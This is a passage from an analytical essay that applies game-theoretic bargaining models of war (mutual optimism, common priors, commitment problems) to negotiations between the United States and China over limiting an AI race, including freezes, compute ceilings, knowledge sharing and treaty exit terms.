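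In the model, mutual optimism can also block a deal when the earlier condition for a deal is met. At *q* = 0.5, S thinks its own chance of winning is 0.45, and a strong D thinks its own chance is 0.7. The excess is 0.15, which is less than the total cost of 0.2, so a deal is possible. S expects only 0.35 from a certain fight, so it would rather give D 0.6 and keep 0.4. But S makes the low offer instead, because that gamble is worth 0.45 to it. In this example, the excess is larger than the costs only if *q* is below one third. When *q* is between one third and 0.6, talks can fail even though both sides would accept an available deal rather than fight. Political scientists call S's gamble the risk-return trade-off.

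At *q* = 0.5, talks fail half the time, and an observer who knows no more than S can't predict which ones. Erik Gartzke makes a similar point about war in *War Is in the Error Term* (1999). He argues that the conditions Fearon identified are necessary but not sufficient, and compares explaining a particular war to explaining why a tossed coin came up heads.

D could try to prevent the failure by telling S that it is strong, but a weak D would say the same thing, since being taken for strong would raise its share from 0.3 to 0.6. Slantchev and Tarar contrast this with a trader who has good private information about a risky asset and wants to hide it so that the other party will still trade. A strong state in a crisis wants to reveal its strength but has no easy way to do so.

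S might also want to raise its offer after a refusal. With only two kinds of opponent, a refusal proves that D is strong, and S would then prefer to offer 0.6. With more kinds, S can remain too optimistic. In Slantchev and Tarar's example, D's chance of winning may be 25, 50 or 75 percent, and each side's cost is again 0.1. Suppose S thinks the middle case has a one-third chance of being true and the strongest case 30 percent. S first offers 0.15, which only the weakest D would accept. After a refusal, S raises its estimate that D is the strongest kind to about 47 percent. This is still too low for S to make an offer that the strongest D would accept, so S would next offer 0.40, and the strongest D would refuse again.

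### Where an AI race departs from the model

In this model, S can offer any share of the prize, but a decisive lead in AI may not be divisible. Powell argued that compensation is one way around this. Fearon also suggests lotteries, which Mafia families have used to allocate construction contracts without a war, but he recognises that domestic politics can make such schemes unworkable.

Talks can fail even without optimism if the prize is indivisible. Suppose both sides agree that A has a 0.65 chance of winning and that each would lose 0.10 of the prize's value by racing. A would then accept no less than 0.55 of the prize, and B would concede no more than 0.75. If the only settlements are victory for A, victory for B or an equal split, none falls in this range. A lottery giving A a 0.65 chance of victory would, but the loser would have to let the winner build the decisive system. Computing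 power is easier to divide, though giving some to a rival also raises that rival's chance of winning.

An agreement could, however, avoid dividing the prize. In Roussel and colleagues' model, two states choose between racing towards superintelligence and pausing. A joint pause removes the risk of catastrophe and leaves each state's chance of winning unchanged. Their formulas imply that both states prefer a joint pause to a joint race, however optimistic each is, because a state that expects to win by racing also expects to win after the pause. In their model, the difficulty is whether each state would keep to the pause, which is the compliance test. In practice, a pause could easily change the odds by giving the follower time to catch up. Roussel and colleagues also leave uncertainty about the size of the gap, and differing beliefs about the danger, to future work.

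A technology race also differs from the ultimatum model in that it has no single moment of fighting. In the model, war starts as soon as D refuses. When a state refuses terms in an AI negotiation, both sides keep building and can meet again the next month. Slantchev and Tarar analyse a variant in which S can always answer a refusal with a new offer, and D can't start a war while S keeps talking. War never happens in this variant, but S never concedes anything because it already has what it wants.

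They consider this result silly as an account of war, because a dissatisfied state in that position would attack. It is less silly as an account of an AI race. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine the United States or China going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something apparently harmless, although they think this could change if the rival's systems were visibly improving themselves very quickly. If the follower has no other way to force a decision, the leader can keep talking for years without agreeing to any limits.

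Delay matters because the costs and dangers of a race build up over time. Suppose the race will last three years and carries a 4 percent risk of catastrophe each year. At the start, the total risk is about 11.5 percent, just enough to make a deal possible in the earlier example. A year later, the remaining risk is about 8 percent. If the two sides' beliefs and other costs have not changed, a deal is no longer possible because there is less danger left to avoid.

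## Can rational rivals go on disagreeing about who is ahead?

Imagine two states whose AI capability can be anything from 0 to 100, with every value equally likely. Each state knows its own value but not the other's. A has 80, so it puts its chance of being ahead at 80 percent. B has 85 and puts its own chance at 85 percent. The two estimates add up to 165 percent, yet neither government is biased or has made a mistake.

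This disagreement is rational, but it may not last. If A finds out that B is just as confident of being ahead, A has learned something about B's capability and should lower its estimate of its own lead. Fey and Ramsay have debated with Slantchev and Tarar whether mutual optimism can survive once each side learns of the other's confidence.

### What a rival's willingness reveals

Suppose the states race only if both want to, and otherwise share the prize equally. If they race, the more capable state wins everything, and each gives up a very small amount to take part. At first, any state above 50 seems to do better by racing. But A can infer from B's willingness to race that B is above 50, and A's 80 beats only 60 percent of the values between 50 and 100. States between 50 and 75 now expect to lose and drop out, so a willing rival must be above 75.

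| What each side infers about a willing rival | A's chance of being ahead, with 80 | B's chance of being ahead, with 85 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 80 percent | 85 percent |
| It is above 50 | 60 percent | 70 percent |
| It is above 75 | 20 percent | 40 percent |

At the last step, both rivals prefer to share the prize. The same reasoning eventually rules out racing at higher values too, so the race never starts.

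In *Mutual Optimism and War*, Fey and Ramsay (2007) illustrate the point with two people who each roll a die in private and may then bet on having the higher number. A player with a four seems to have good odds, but nobody with a three or less would accept the bet, so that player can at best tie. Players with fives then decline for the same reason. Players with sixes decline too, because they could only tie with another six and betting has a small cost.

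Fey and Ramsay then prove a general theorem, that rational states never go to war because of mutual optimism. It has three main premises:

1. The two sides have a common prior, meaning that they would hold the same beliefs if they had the same information.
2. War needs both sides' consent. Either can have a peaceful settlement instead, on terms that don't depend on who asks for it.
3. When war is about to start, it is common knowledge that both sides are willing. Each knows it, each knows that the other knows it, and so on without end.

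The proof considers all the situations in which war would break out. By the third premise, this set is the same for both sides. Averaged over the set, A's chance of winning must be at least its share of the settlement plus its cost of fighting, since otherwise A would have settled. The same goes for B. The two sides' chances of winning add up to 1, and so do their shares of the settlement. Adding the two conditions would therefore make 1 at least as large as 1 plus the combined costs of fighting, which is impossible if fighting costs anything.

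Aumann (1976), in *Agreeing to Disagree*, proved that two people with the same prior can't hold different estimates of an event's probability if those estimates are common knowledge. In his example, two people know nothing about a coin's bias, and each tosses it once in private. One gets heads and puts the chance of heads on the next toss at two thirds, while the other gets tails and puts it at one third. When they tell each other their estimates, each can work out what the other saw, and both move to one half. If each might have made several tosses, one exchange may not be enough, because an estimate of two thirds could come from one toss or from four. But they will eventually agree if they keep exchanging revised estimates.

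The theorem requires more than knowing the other person's estimate. Aumann gives an example in which two people know each other's estimates, one half and one third, and still disagree because one of them isn't sure that the other knows. People who share their estimates must also trust each other's statements, which rivals rarely do. Fey and Ramsay avoid this problem by relying on actions, since a state that is about to go to war has shown that it is willing to fight.

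### Whether one side can impose peace

Slantchev and Tarar accept the mathematics but reject the second premise. If war needs both sides' consent, either side can impose peace on the other, even on terms the other finds worse than war. In one of their examples, neither side is uncertain about anything. States S and D each have an even chance of winning and would each lose 0.25 by fighting, so war is worth 0.25 to each. The settlement gives S 0.8 and D 0.2. D would rather fight but has to accept the settlement because S chooses to negotiate. The model produces peace here even though there was no optimism to remove. They point out that, by the same rule, the United States could have won the later phase of the Iraq war by declining to fight the insurgents.

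They also show that the theorem breaks down if standing firm brings even a small advantage. Suppose standing firm gains S 0.05 if D is satisfied, because D then asks for negotiations first, but leads to a war that leaves S 0.55 worse off if D is dissatisfied. S will stand firm whenever it puts the chance of a dissatisfied D below about 8 percent, and sometimes D will turn out to be dissatisfied and the two will fight.

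Fey and Ramsay suggest that two states on the brink of war could use a hotline, since at least one of them would want to call with an offer the other would accept. Slantchev and Tarar reply that if states could always count on that call, a weak state, like a strong one, would refuse the first offer to get the better one. The caller would then learn nothing about its rival's strength from a refusal and would have no reason to offer more. In their view, a state in a crisis learns about its rival's strength mainly from actions that carry a real risk of war.

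Slantchev and Tarar seem right about most conflicts, because a country can't turn down an invasion the way it could turn down a bet. Naval battles in the age of sail were closer to bets, since an admiral could often sail away. The political scientist David Lindsey used this fact in a test summarized in Marginal Revolution's *British naval commanders were somewhat rational in avoiding battles* (2019). If both fleets could leave, a visibly weaker one would do so, so visible strength should predict the winner only where one fleet couldn't escape.

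Lindsey found no correlation in the battles both sides had chosen, as expected. Commanders therefore seem to have drawn sensible conclusions from what they could see. But Fey and Ramsay's theorem implies that such battles should not have happened, so at least one of its premises must not have held at sea. Perhaps the admirals had different priors, or had orders that discouraged retreat.

### When either side can race alone

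An AI race is more like an invasion than a bet, because either government can keep racing without the other's consent, while a limit requires both to agree. The 2007 theorem therefore gives little basis for expecting the rivals to reason their way out of mutual optimism.

Fey and Ramsay later argued, in *Mutual Optimism and Choosing to Fight* (2011) and *Reasoning about War with Uncertainty about Victory* (2019), that mutual optimism is neither necessary nor sufficient for war when either side can start one. They define mutual optimism as each side preferring war to a fixed settlement, judging only from its own information. This is stricter than requiring the two sides' estimates of their chances of winning to add up to more than 100 percent, because each side's optimism must also outweigh its costs of war.

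In their main example, each state may have a new weapon, only a defence against it, or neither, and the three cases are equally likely. A state knows its own case but not its rival's. The table gives a state's chance of winning.

| The state has | Rival has the weapon | Rival has only the defence | Rival has neither | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The weapon | 50 percent | 30 percent | 90 percent | 57 percent |
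| Only the defence | 70 percent | 50 percent | 50 percent | 57 percent |
| Neither | 10 percent | 50 percent | 50 percent | 37 percent |

The settlement gives each side half. If war reduces each side's payoff by less than about 0.067, a state with either the weapon or the defence expects to do better by fighting. Yet only states with the weapon start wars. The defence gives a state an advantage only over a rival with the weapon, and that rival will attack regardless. The defended state's decision matters only if its rival holds back, and its chances against such a rival are even. So two states with defences stay at peace although both are optimistic, while a state with the weapon attacks a state with neither, even though the state it attacks was never optimistic.

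Fey and Ramsay prove that, with a fixed settlement, some risk of war is unavoidable if either state could turn out to be optimistic, even if the other is not. They compare mutual optimism to two students being in a shared office. If the light is sometimes on when only one student is there, the presence of both can't be what explains it. This matters for AI because Beijing may well think it is behind, and Washington's confidence alone could still prevent an agreement on fixed terms.

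In Slantchev and Tarar's ultimatum model, by contrast, talks fail only if both sides are optimistic. Fey and Ramsay object that this is true by definition, since Slantchev and Tarar define the state making the offer as optimistic exactly when it makes the low offer. They also show that the result no longer holds once the rival is even slightly uncertain about that state's strength. Both objections are fair, but Slantchev and Tarar are still right that a state can sometimes satisfy an optimistic rival by offering it more, which a fixed settlement doesn't allow.

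In the example of A and B, the outcome depends on who has to consent. When racing needed both sides' consent, their reasoning led to peace. Suppose instead that the race continues unless both sign an agreement to share the prize equally. Their values are still 80 and 85, and racing reduces each side's payoff by 0.1. A state should consider only the cases in which its rival signs, because otherwise its own signature changes nothing. At first, states with values up to 60 would sign. But a state with 50 is ahead of five sixths of the rivals below 60, so it would rather race. That leaves only states up to 36, then only those up to about 22, and eventually the same kind of reasoning leads every state not to sign.

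This collapse also depends on decisiveness, which is how strongly a small lead raises the chance of winning. In the example so far, the more capable state always wins. If it won only 55 percent of the time, even a state with a capability of 100 would expect 0.45 of the prize from racing, and every state would sign for half the prize.

### Disagreement that survives shared evidence

So far the two sides have disagreed only because they had different information, but they may also start from different priors. Aumann reports the game theorist John Harsanyi's view that people who have always had the same information have no rational basis for assigning different probabilities. But Aumann also observes that people who respect each other's opinions still disagree about probabilities.

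A common prior is more plausible when there is a long record to learn from, as with coins and dice. No such record exists for races to build very powerful AI, so each government has to start from its own judgement of what will decide the contest, and two sensible governments could judge differently.

More evidence may reduce the disagreement without ending it. Suppose Washington starts out 80 percent confident that the United States will win, and Beijing 70 percent confident that China will. Both see a test result that is three times as likely if the United States is going to win as if China is. Under Bayes' rule, Washington's estimate of its own chance rises to 92 percent and Beijing's falls to 44 percent. The sum of the two estimates drops from 150 percent to 136, still far above the 100 percent it would be if they agreed.

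Leaders may also overrate themselves. The political scientist Dominic Johnson argued in *Overconfidence and War* (2004) that people tend to think too well of their own abilities and prospects, and that this tendency, which evolution may have favoured, helps to cause wars. But Fey and Ramsay show that their 2007 theorem still holds under some biases, such as ignoring bad news. A leader who ignores bad news merely keeps an earlier estimate, and two such estimates that rest on a common prior still can't both be high enough for war. The theorem can fail when leaders reason worse than that, for instance by ruling out the truth. Fey and Ramsay also prove that a model with flawed reasoning can be translated into one with different priors, and vice versa.

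A subtler mistake can make war look better than it is. *A Game-Free Microfoundation of Mutual Optimism* (2019) considers leaders who know how strong their rival might be and how often they would win, but overlook how the two are related. In its simplest example, each state has resources worth either 1 or 0, with equal probability, and the winner takes everything. States with equal resources are equally likely to win. Suppose a richer state beats a poorer one 90 percent of the time and victory reduces the winner's payoff by 0.05.

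A rich state that reasons correctly values war at 0.915, less than the 1 it already has. A careless one multiplies its average chance of winning, 0.7, by the average prize net of cost, 1.45, and gets 1.015, because it overlooks that the prize is largest when the rival is strong and victory is least likely. A government could make the same mistake about AI if it imagined the gains from defeating a strong competitor but used its odds of defeating an average one.

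The information that reaches leaders may be biased too. Suppose officials in each capital receive ten favourable reports on their country's AI and ten unfavourable ones, and pass on nine of the favourable but only three of the unfavourable. Each leader then reads twelve reports, three quarters of them favourable. Leaders who knew how their officials chose could correct for it, so the optimism lasts only if they underestimate the filtering. They may well do so, since officials have little reason to admit to it. Companies that want investment or subsidies also have reason to sound successful. But an agency that wants a larger budget may exaggerate the rival's strength.

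### What an offer to freeze reveals

If Beijing proposed a freeze on both countries' AI programs, Washington might conclude that China was losing, much as Bessent took China's willingness to talk as a sign that the United States was ahead. An American proposal could likewise persuade Beijing that the United States feared losing its lead.

How much a government should infer about a rival's weakness from an offer to freeze development depends on how much more likely a weak state is to make the offer than a strong one. Suppose Washington initially thinks China is equally likely to be weak or strong. If a weak China would propose a freeze 80 percent of the time and a strong China 20 percent of the time, a proposal should raise Washington's estimate of the chance that China is weak from 50 percent to 80 percent. If a strong China would propose one 60 percent of the time, the estimate should rise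 only to 57 percent. A strong state has good reason to propose a freeze if it thinks the race is dangerous or doubts that its lead will decide the outcome. A proposal is therefore the most reliable sign of weakness when both governments consider the race safe and a lead decisive.

A freeze would stop both programs where they stand, so a follower that expected to catch up would gain little by proposing one. If a follower does propose a freeze, this is better evidence that it expects to fall further behind than that it is behind now. A leader may propose one because it expects the follower to catch up. An insincere proposal may reveal nothing, since both strong and weak states could make one to look reasonable.

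A second example from Fey and Ramsay shows that the reading can also be self-fulfilling. One third of states have a hidden vulnerability. States without it beat states with it 65 percent of the time, and all other contests are even. If war costs each side a tenth of the value in dispute, no state prefers war to an equal split on its own information. Peace is then stable if all states expect each other to hold back, because restraint reveals nothing about which states are vulnerable.

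But suppose the strengths and costs stay the same and everyone expects only vulnerable states to hold back. A strong state will then conclude that a rival that holds back is vulnerable, and it will expect 0.55 from attacking, more than its half of the settlement. War breaks out in eight of the nine possible pairings, although no state was optimistic to begin with.

In AI talks, both governments might believe that only a losing state would propose limits. A strong state would then avoid proposing them, and the belief would seem confirmed. The two could ask a third country to make the proposal so that neither had to go first, but each would still draw conclusions from the other's acceptance.

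Bessent's inference looks weak by this standard. The Chinese had shown they were willing to talk, but talking would not have required them to give up any capability. They could have agreed to talk just as easily if they believed they were ahead.

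## What terms could two states that both claim the lead accept?

Most of the examples so far divide the prize into fixed shares, so both sides know what a deal would give them. But what a state gains from an actual limit on AI usually depends on where its program stands when the limit takes effect. Two states that disagree about who is ahead will therefore value the same terms differently, which can help a negotiation as well as hurt it.

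### Freezes and ceilings

A freeze on both programs suits a state that thinks it is ahead, because the freeze would preserve its lead. If two rivals each think they are ahead, both may sign for this reason, even though each thinks the other is wrong about who leads.

Suppose a freeze gives 0.65 of a prize worth 1 to the state that is really ahead and 0.35 to the other. Each state is 80 percent sure it is ahead today, so it expects 0.8 × 0.65 + 0.2 × 0.35, or 0.59, from a freeze. Each also thinks it has a 65 percent chance of winning the race and would lose 0.10 by racing, so it expects 0.55 from racing. Both states sign because they expect more from the freeze. No fixed division could have satisfied both, because each would have demanded at least 0.55, for a total of 1.10.

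The state that is wrong about being in the lead gets only 0.35, but it may still be better off than if it had raced. If its true chance of winning was 40 percent, racing would have been worth 0.30 to it.

Each state should also ask why the other is willing to agree, as Fey and Ramsay's dice players do. But unlike a bet on dice, a freeze spares both sides the burden of racing. A rival can therefore want a freeze without knowing anything special about its own program, so its willingness need not lead the other state to back out.

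A ceiling sets the same limit for both states, and the follower may still catch up to it. If the two end up level, each gets 0.50, so two states that each expect 0.55 from racing will refuse. A state that thinks it is behind but catching up has the opposite preferences. The table also includes such a state, which gives itself a 20 percent chance of being ahead today and a 55 percent chance of winning.

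| What the state believes | Racing | Freeze | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| It is probably ahead and will probably win | 0.55 | 0.59 | 0.50 |
| It is probably behind but catching up | 0.45 | 0.41 | 0.50 |

Two states can agree on a freeze if both think they are ahead, or on a ceiling if both think they are catching up. If one thinks it is ahead and the other thinks it is catching up, they can agree on neither. Judging by what officials and companies have said, this is probably the case for Washington and Beijing.

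A higher ceiling might bring the two states closer to agreement. If American models are about seven months ahead, as *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* assumes, a ceiling at today's American level would erase the lead in roughly seven months. A ceiling that American developers needed two years to reach would preserve the lead for those two years, but it would not reduce the danger of anything they built in the meantime.

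A ceiling on training compute might appeal to both sides, because better data and algorithms would keep improving models under it. Brundage and Werner (2025) point out in *America First Meets Safety First* that DeepSeek's R1 outperformed several top American models with a fraction of the computing power. Beijing might conclude from this that its engineers would do well under a cap, and Washington might think the same of its own because American laboratories have the most capable models.

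### Who would gain from slowing down

Chinese commentators suspect that a slowdown would preserve America's lead. In the Global Times article that Sputnik republished, Ma Jihua, a telecoms expert, argued that American companies talk of slowing down to put pressure on China and stop competitors from closing the gap. Ma predicted that no company would slow down, since each wants the others to slow down while it keeps going.

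The suspicion has some basis, whatever the companies' motives. When Amodei called for a slower pace in September, he also asked for tighter controls on chip exports to China and action against distillation by Chinese laboratories. A freeze with tighter controls is worse for the follower than a freeze alone, because the follower would have fewer chips when the freeze ended.

The same article reports the opposite fear from Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the US House of Representatives, who said that a moratorium would make the United States lose its edge over China. Both could be right, because Johnson seems to have had in mind a halt that China would not join, whereas Ma was thinking of one that would hold China back.

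At the September summit, Xi urged safeguards and Trump resisted curbs, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). Days later, Trump said he did not want to work with Xi on governing AI because it would hurt American companies, as reported in KSL's *Trump says working with Xi on AI would hurt US companies*. Trump's resistance is surprising if a freeze suits the leader, but he may expect the American lead to grow, or he may count the products of the race as benefits that a limit would take away. Either would make racing worth more than a freeze. Xi's position is also less surprising than it looks, since a general call for safeguards would not stop Chinese laboratories from catching up.

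### Sharing knowledge with the follower

A leader could instead compensate the follower for giving up part of the race. *The IAEA Solution*, a preliminary paper by Stafford and Trager (2022), models a bargain in which the leader does this by sharing technical knowledge. The title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps states without nuclear weapons to use nuclear power.

In the model, two states build up AI knowledge over many rounds. In each round, a state can pay for research, which may produce a discovery and may also cause an accident that harms both states. Any discovery could yield transformative AI, which benefits the first state to reach it and harms the other from then on. Until then, the states split the benefits of the knowledge they both have, and a state that knows more keeps all the benefits of its extra knowledge.

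Under the bargain, the follower does no research. Each time the leader makes a discovery, it gives the follower one older discovery, so the gap between them stays the same. If either state breaks these terms, the bargain ends for good and both do what they would have done without it, which usually means racing. The leader gains because it is sure to reach transformative AI first, and the follower gains because it gets knowledge without paying for research. Both suffer fewer accidents because only one of them is experimenting.

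The leader will share and the follower will stop racing only if the gap between them is the right size. A follower close behind has too good a chance of winning to give up, and a leader far ahead has too little to fear from a race to keep sharing. In one of Stafford and Trager's numerical examples, the bargain works only if the leader is exactly two discoveries ahead. If it is one ahead, the follower prefers to race, and if it is three or more ahead, the leader prefers to stop sharing.

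This "Goldilocks effect" appears when ordinary AI advances are moderately valuable. If they are worth less, a large enough gap always prevents a race, sometimes because a distant follower gives up without compensation. If they are worth much more, no gap prevents a race.

Higher stakes can make the bargain easier to reach. When Stafford and Trager cut the harm from losing the race to a quarter of its original level, the follower became willing to accept the bargain at any gap, but the leader no longer feared a race enough to share anything.

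Sharing knowledge with a follower is often a better way to stop it from racing than paying it. A follower that received one large sum could keep racing anyway. If the leader paid in instalments, its lead would grow while the follower stood still, until the leader could safely stop paying. A follower that foresaw this would start racing earlier, so a leader that expected that response would never start paying. Shared knowledge avoids this problem because it keeps the follower close enough to resume the race.

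In the basic model, both states know the gap exactly, so the model leaves out mutual optimism. Suppose the United States is two discoveries ahead, but Washington believes it is three ahead and Beijing believes it is only one behind. With the example's numbers, Washington would see no need to share and Beijing would see no reason to stop its research, although the bargain would suit both. If both states claimed the lead, each would offer to be the one that shares, and neither would agree to give up its research.

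Another difficulty is that Washington has less to offer Chinese developers if they can already learn a good deal from the answers of American models, as American companies complain they do through distillation.

### Choosing a yardstick

Negotiators can't write a freeze or a ceiling on capability without a way to measure it. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), proposed using perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A language model gives a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next, and its perplexity is low if it gave high probabilities to the tokens that did. A model that always gave the right token a one-in-four chance would have a perplexity of 4.

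Pachocki proposed that companies agree on limits based partly on this measure, and that none cross a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. Eight days later OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, backed the proposal. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that broke it.

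Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He praised OpenAI for publishing its figures and released Anthropic's own, but saw three drawbacks in using perplexity as a limit. Perplexity covers only pretraining, the first stage of training, and misses the reinforcement learning that follows, in which models learn to solve problems and write code. Developers can also shift the number by changing how they train or test a model. Finally, limiting pretraining would push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which could be more dangerous.

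The first drawback looks serious, because models with similar pretraining scores can differ in capability. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of the reply, lists three versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet that had nearly the same pretraining score but scored 130, 133 and 140 on a capability index. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 predicted text better than its o3 model, yet scored 137 on the index against o3's 149. The blogger thezvi noticed in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) that OpenAI's perplexity scores hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. A freeze on perplexity in 2023 would therefore have allowed most of the progress OpenAI made until late 2025.

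A limit for American and Chinese laboratories would need to test models on a common text that none of the laboratories had used in training. OpenAI measured its models on its own internal source code, according to KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026), and outsiders can't repeat the test because they can't see the code. Anthropic also used its own code, so one can compare how fast the two companies' scores improve but not the scores themselves.

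Kaplan prefers to combine several measures, including overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring and how much AI speeds up AI research. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* had already proposed tracking how much of the company's research AI does, how well people oversee AI agents and how the company divides its computing power. These measures track the danger more closely than perplexity does, and several measures are harder to game than one. But they also give two governments more to argue about, since each will want extra weight on the measures that favour it.

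### Terms that depend on later results

A freeze works somewhat like a bet on who is ahead, and negotiators could deliberately write such a bet into an agreement. A buyer and a seller who disagree about how well an invention will sell can agree on a royalty instead of a fixed price. Similarly, two states could agree that what each may do will depend on a later measurement.

In the earlier example, A put its chance of winning at 70 percent, B put its own at 65 percent, and no division of the prize satisfied both. Suppose they agree to test both programs in a year. The higher scorer gets a share *s* of the prize, perhaps as permitted computing power, and the lower scorer gets the rest. If each is as confident about the test as it was about the race, A expects 0.3 + 0.4*s* and B expects 0.35 + 0.3*s*. A needs 0.60 and B needs 0.55, so both will sign if *s* is at least 0.75. At 0.8, A expects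 0.62 and B expects 0.59.

Terms like these also discourage bluffing, because a state that claimed to lead but privately doubted it would expect to lose the test and would probably refuse. However, the loser gets only 0.2 and may prefer to go back to racing rather than comply.

The test is the main weakness. Since the higher scorer gets more, both states have a reason to train their models for the test, and they could end up racing to raise their scores. If the agreement instead put stricter limits on the higher scorer, each state would have a reason to hide its best model, and two states that sincerely thought they led would not sign.

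Even an honest tester can change a ranking by revising its test. When Artificial Analysis revised its index, the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro dropped down the ranking. If a treaty had used that index, the revision could have suddenly changed China's rights under it. The parties would have to fix the test in advance, but that would make it easier for developers to train their models for it.

### Expiry and exit

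A state that is unsure of its standing may accept a limit more readily if the limit is temporary. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, by Lennart Finke, surveys the termination provisions of earlier agreements on nuclear and biological weapons, warships, the climate and the ozone layer. None of the agreements set out conditions for ending the whole treaty once it had done its job. The provisions mostly cover a state that wants to leave early.

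Finke recommends that an AI agreement initially last five years, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the limits. If the parties could not agree on those conditions, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end. A state could also withdraw after extraordinary events, with four months' notice.

The four-month notice period comes from a scenario in which a country outside the agreement gets enough chips for a training run at the limit and starts to build a data centre. The fastest such construction so far took about four months, so a signatory that gave notice when building began could resume development before the outsider was ready. Earlier arms treaties had longer notice periods, with six months in the 1991 treaty on strategic nuclear arms and two years in the Washington Naval Treaty.

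But Finke chose this four-month notice period with outsiders in mind, and it might not protect the two main rivals from each other. If the United States were seven months ahead when it gave notice, China could not catch up in four months. A state could also prepare in secret before giving notice, leaving the other less time to respond than the treaty provides.

The end date also causes trouble because, as Finke notes, developers who expect an agreement to lapse can spend its last months preparing to expand. Conditions for relaxing the limits are open to manipulation too. Companies that want to resume development will try to satisfy the wording of a condition regardless of its purpose. If the condition is that no AI accidents occur, someone who wants to keep the limits could cause one.

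### Denying AI to third parties

An agreement to keep dangerous AI from terrorists or other states avoids much of this problem. If the spread of such systems would lower each rival's payoff by 0.05, each gains 0.05 from preventing it, however likely it thinks it is to win.

The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman made a related argument about nuclear weapons in *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* (2015). In their account, the superpowers colluded to keep their own friends from getting the bomb. Each might have gained an advantage by letting its friends have it, but both were better off if neither did.

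Stafford and Trager put more weight on what the other states received. Washington and Moscow had agreed by the end of 1966 to ban transfers of nuclear weapons technology, but many states objected to a permanent division between states with nuclear weapons and states without them. The UN General Assembly approved the treaty in 1968 only after the superpowers had added promises to share civilian nuclear technology. Some historians doubt that Washington made these promises to win the other states' support. Still, the episode suggests that two AI leaders could agree with each other quite easily and then face demands from other states.

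Scholars at Tsinghua University in Beijing see a common interest between China and the United States. In *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026), Xiao Qian warns that small groups or even individuals could gain biological capabilities that only advanced state laboratories once had, and says that neither country would benefit. But in the same volume, Sun Chenghao denies that cooperation would mean a "G2" of the two powers, and favours sharing open-source technology with poorer countries. Beijing would find it awkward to do that while helping Washington restrict access.

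Openly released models sharpen the conflict. Sputnik quotes an analysis by the bank JPMorgan, which found that Chinese open models released this summer came close to the best American ones, and that China competes on cost, openness and distribution. A ban on releasing powerful weights would therefore hurt China more than the United States. If the two states set the threshold just above today's best open models, American companies could keep selling access to closed models beyond it, while Chinese companies would have to give up the strategy that wins them users abroad. China might ask for something in return, such as chips, and the two states would again be bargaining over their own race.

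### Parallel measures instead of a treaty

Given these obstacles, each country could make its own AI safer without waiting for the other. Sheehan (2026) argues for this approach, which he calls "AI safety in parallel", in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*. Each government would take the measures its own security requires, and the two would exchange information on threats and on ways to test models. Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI at the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, thinks binding, enforceable agreements are probably impossible for now.

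Some exchanges could help a rival build more capable systems as well as safer ones. Sheehan's rule of thumb is that the gain in safety should greatly outweigh the gain in capability. If a technique made a model 25 percent safer and only 2 percent more capable, the United States should want even its adversaries to use it.

Each side would also learn from the talks how seriously the other takes the risks. Officials who know nothing about a rival's safeguards tend to assume that it has none. Sheehan thinks that officials can soon tell from a detailed conversation whether the other side has thought hard about a problem, even if they don't believe everything they hear.

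Parallel measures avoid the signing problem, even if both states think they lead, because neither gives up anything in exchange for the other's restraint. For the same reason, they can't produce a limit that is worth accepting only if the rival accepts it too. Suppose slowing down alone would leave a state 0.10 worse off, but slowing down together would leave each 0.05 better off. Each would then keep going, even though both would prefer to slow down together. Sheehan accepts that parallel measures may not be enough, depending on how the technology develops.

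Sheehan also opposes trading looser chip controls for more safety from China, arguing that a government won't do difficult safety work well as a half-hearted concession. This argument is persuasive for research and testing, where effort matters and is hard to observe. It is less persuasive for a cap on computing power, which reduces the danger equally whether a state accepts it out of conviction or in exchange for chips.

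## Would a state that believes it leads keep its promise?

Two states that each claim the lead may both sign a freeze, but either may later find that it would do better by secretly resuming development.

### How shifting power undermines a promise

In *War as a Commitment Problem*, Powell (2006) studies two states that divide a stream of benefits one instalment at a time. Either can start a fight at any point, which destroys some of the benefits but lets the winner keep the rest for good. Neither state can bind itself to a future division.

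Suppose power is about to shift from B to A. To keep B from attacking now, A can offer B all of the current period's disputed benefits. But A can't credibly promise B much after that, because a stronger A will insist on at least what it could then win by fighting. If the current benefits and the credible part of A's promise are together worth less to B than fighting now, B will fight.

For example, let each instalment be worth 1, let fighting destroy a tenth of everything, and let a benefit in the next period be worth 0.9 of what it would be worth today. The whole stream is then worth 10. B has a 60 percent chance of winning today, so fighting is worth 0.6 × 0.9 × 10 = 5.4 to it. In the next period its chance will drop to 40 percent. A could then get 5.4 by fighting, so it will leave B no more than 4.6, which is worth 4.14 today. Even if B takes the whole current instalment, waiting is worth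 only 1 + 4.14 = 5.14, which is less than 5.4. B therefore fights, even though both states know the odds and a peaceful division would have saved a tenth of the total.

In general, bargaining breaks down when the shift in power from one period to the next is larger than what the two sides would save by not fighting. If the states are very patient and a fight would destroy a tenth of the benefits they are bargaining over, a shift of about 11 percentage points in the chance of winning is enough. In a later handbook chapter, *Commitment Problems and Shifting Power as a Cause of Conflict*, Powell admits that shifts this large may be uncommon, partly because a state that is losing ground can spend more on arms. In an AI race, that spending may come too late because a new chip factory takes years to build.

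More information doesn't necessarily help with a problem of this kind. Powell gives the example of Britain, which was unsure of Hitler's aims for much of the 1930s and became more willing to fight as it grew more certain of them.

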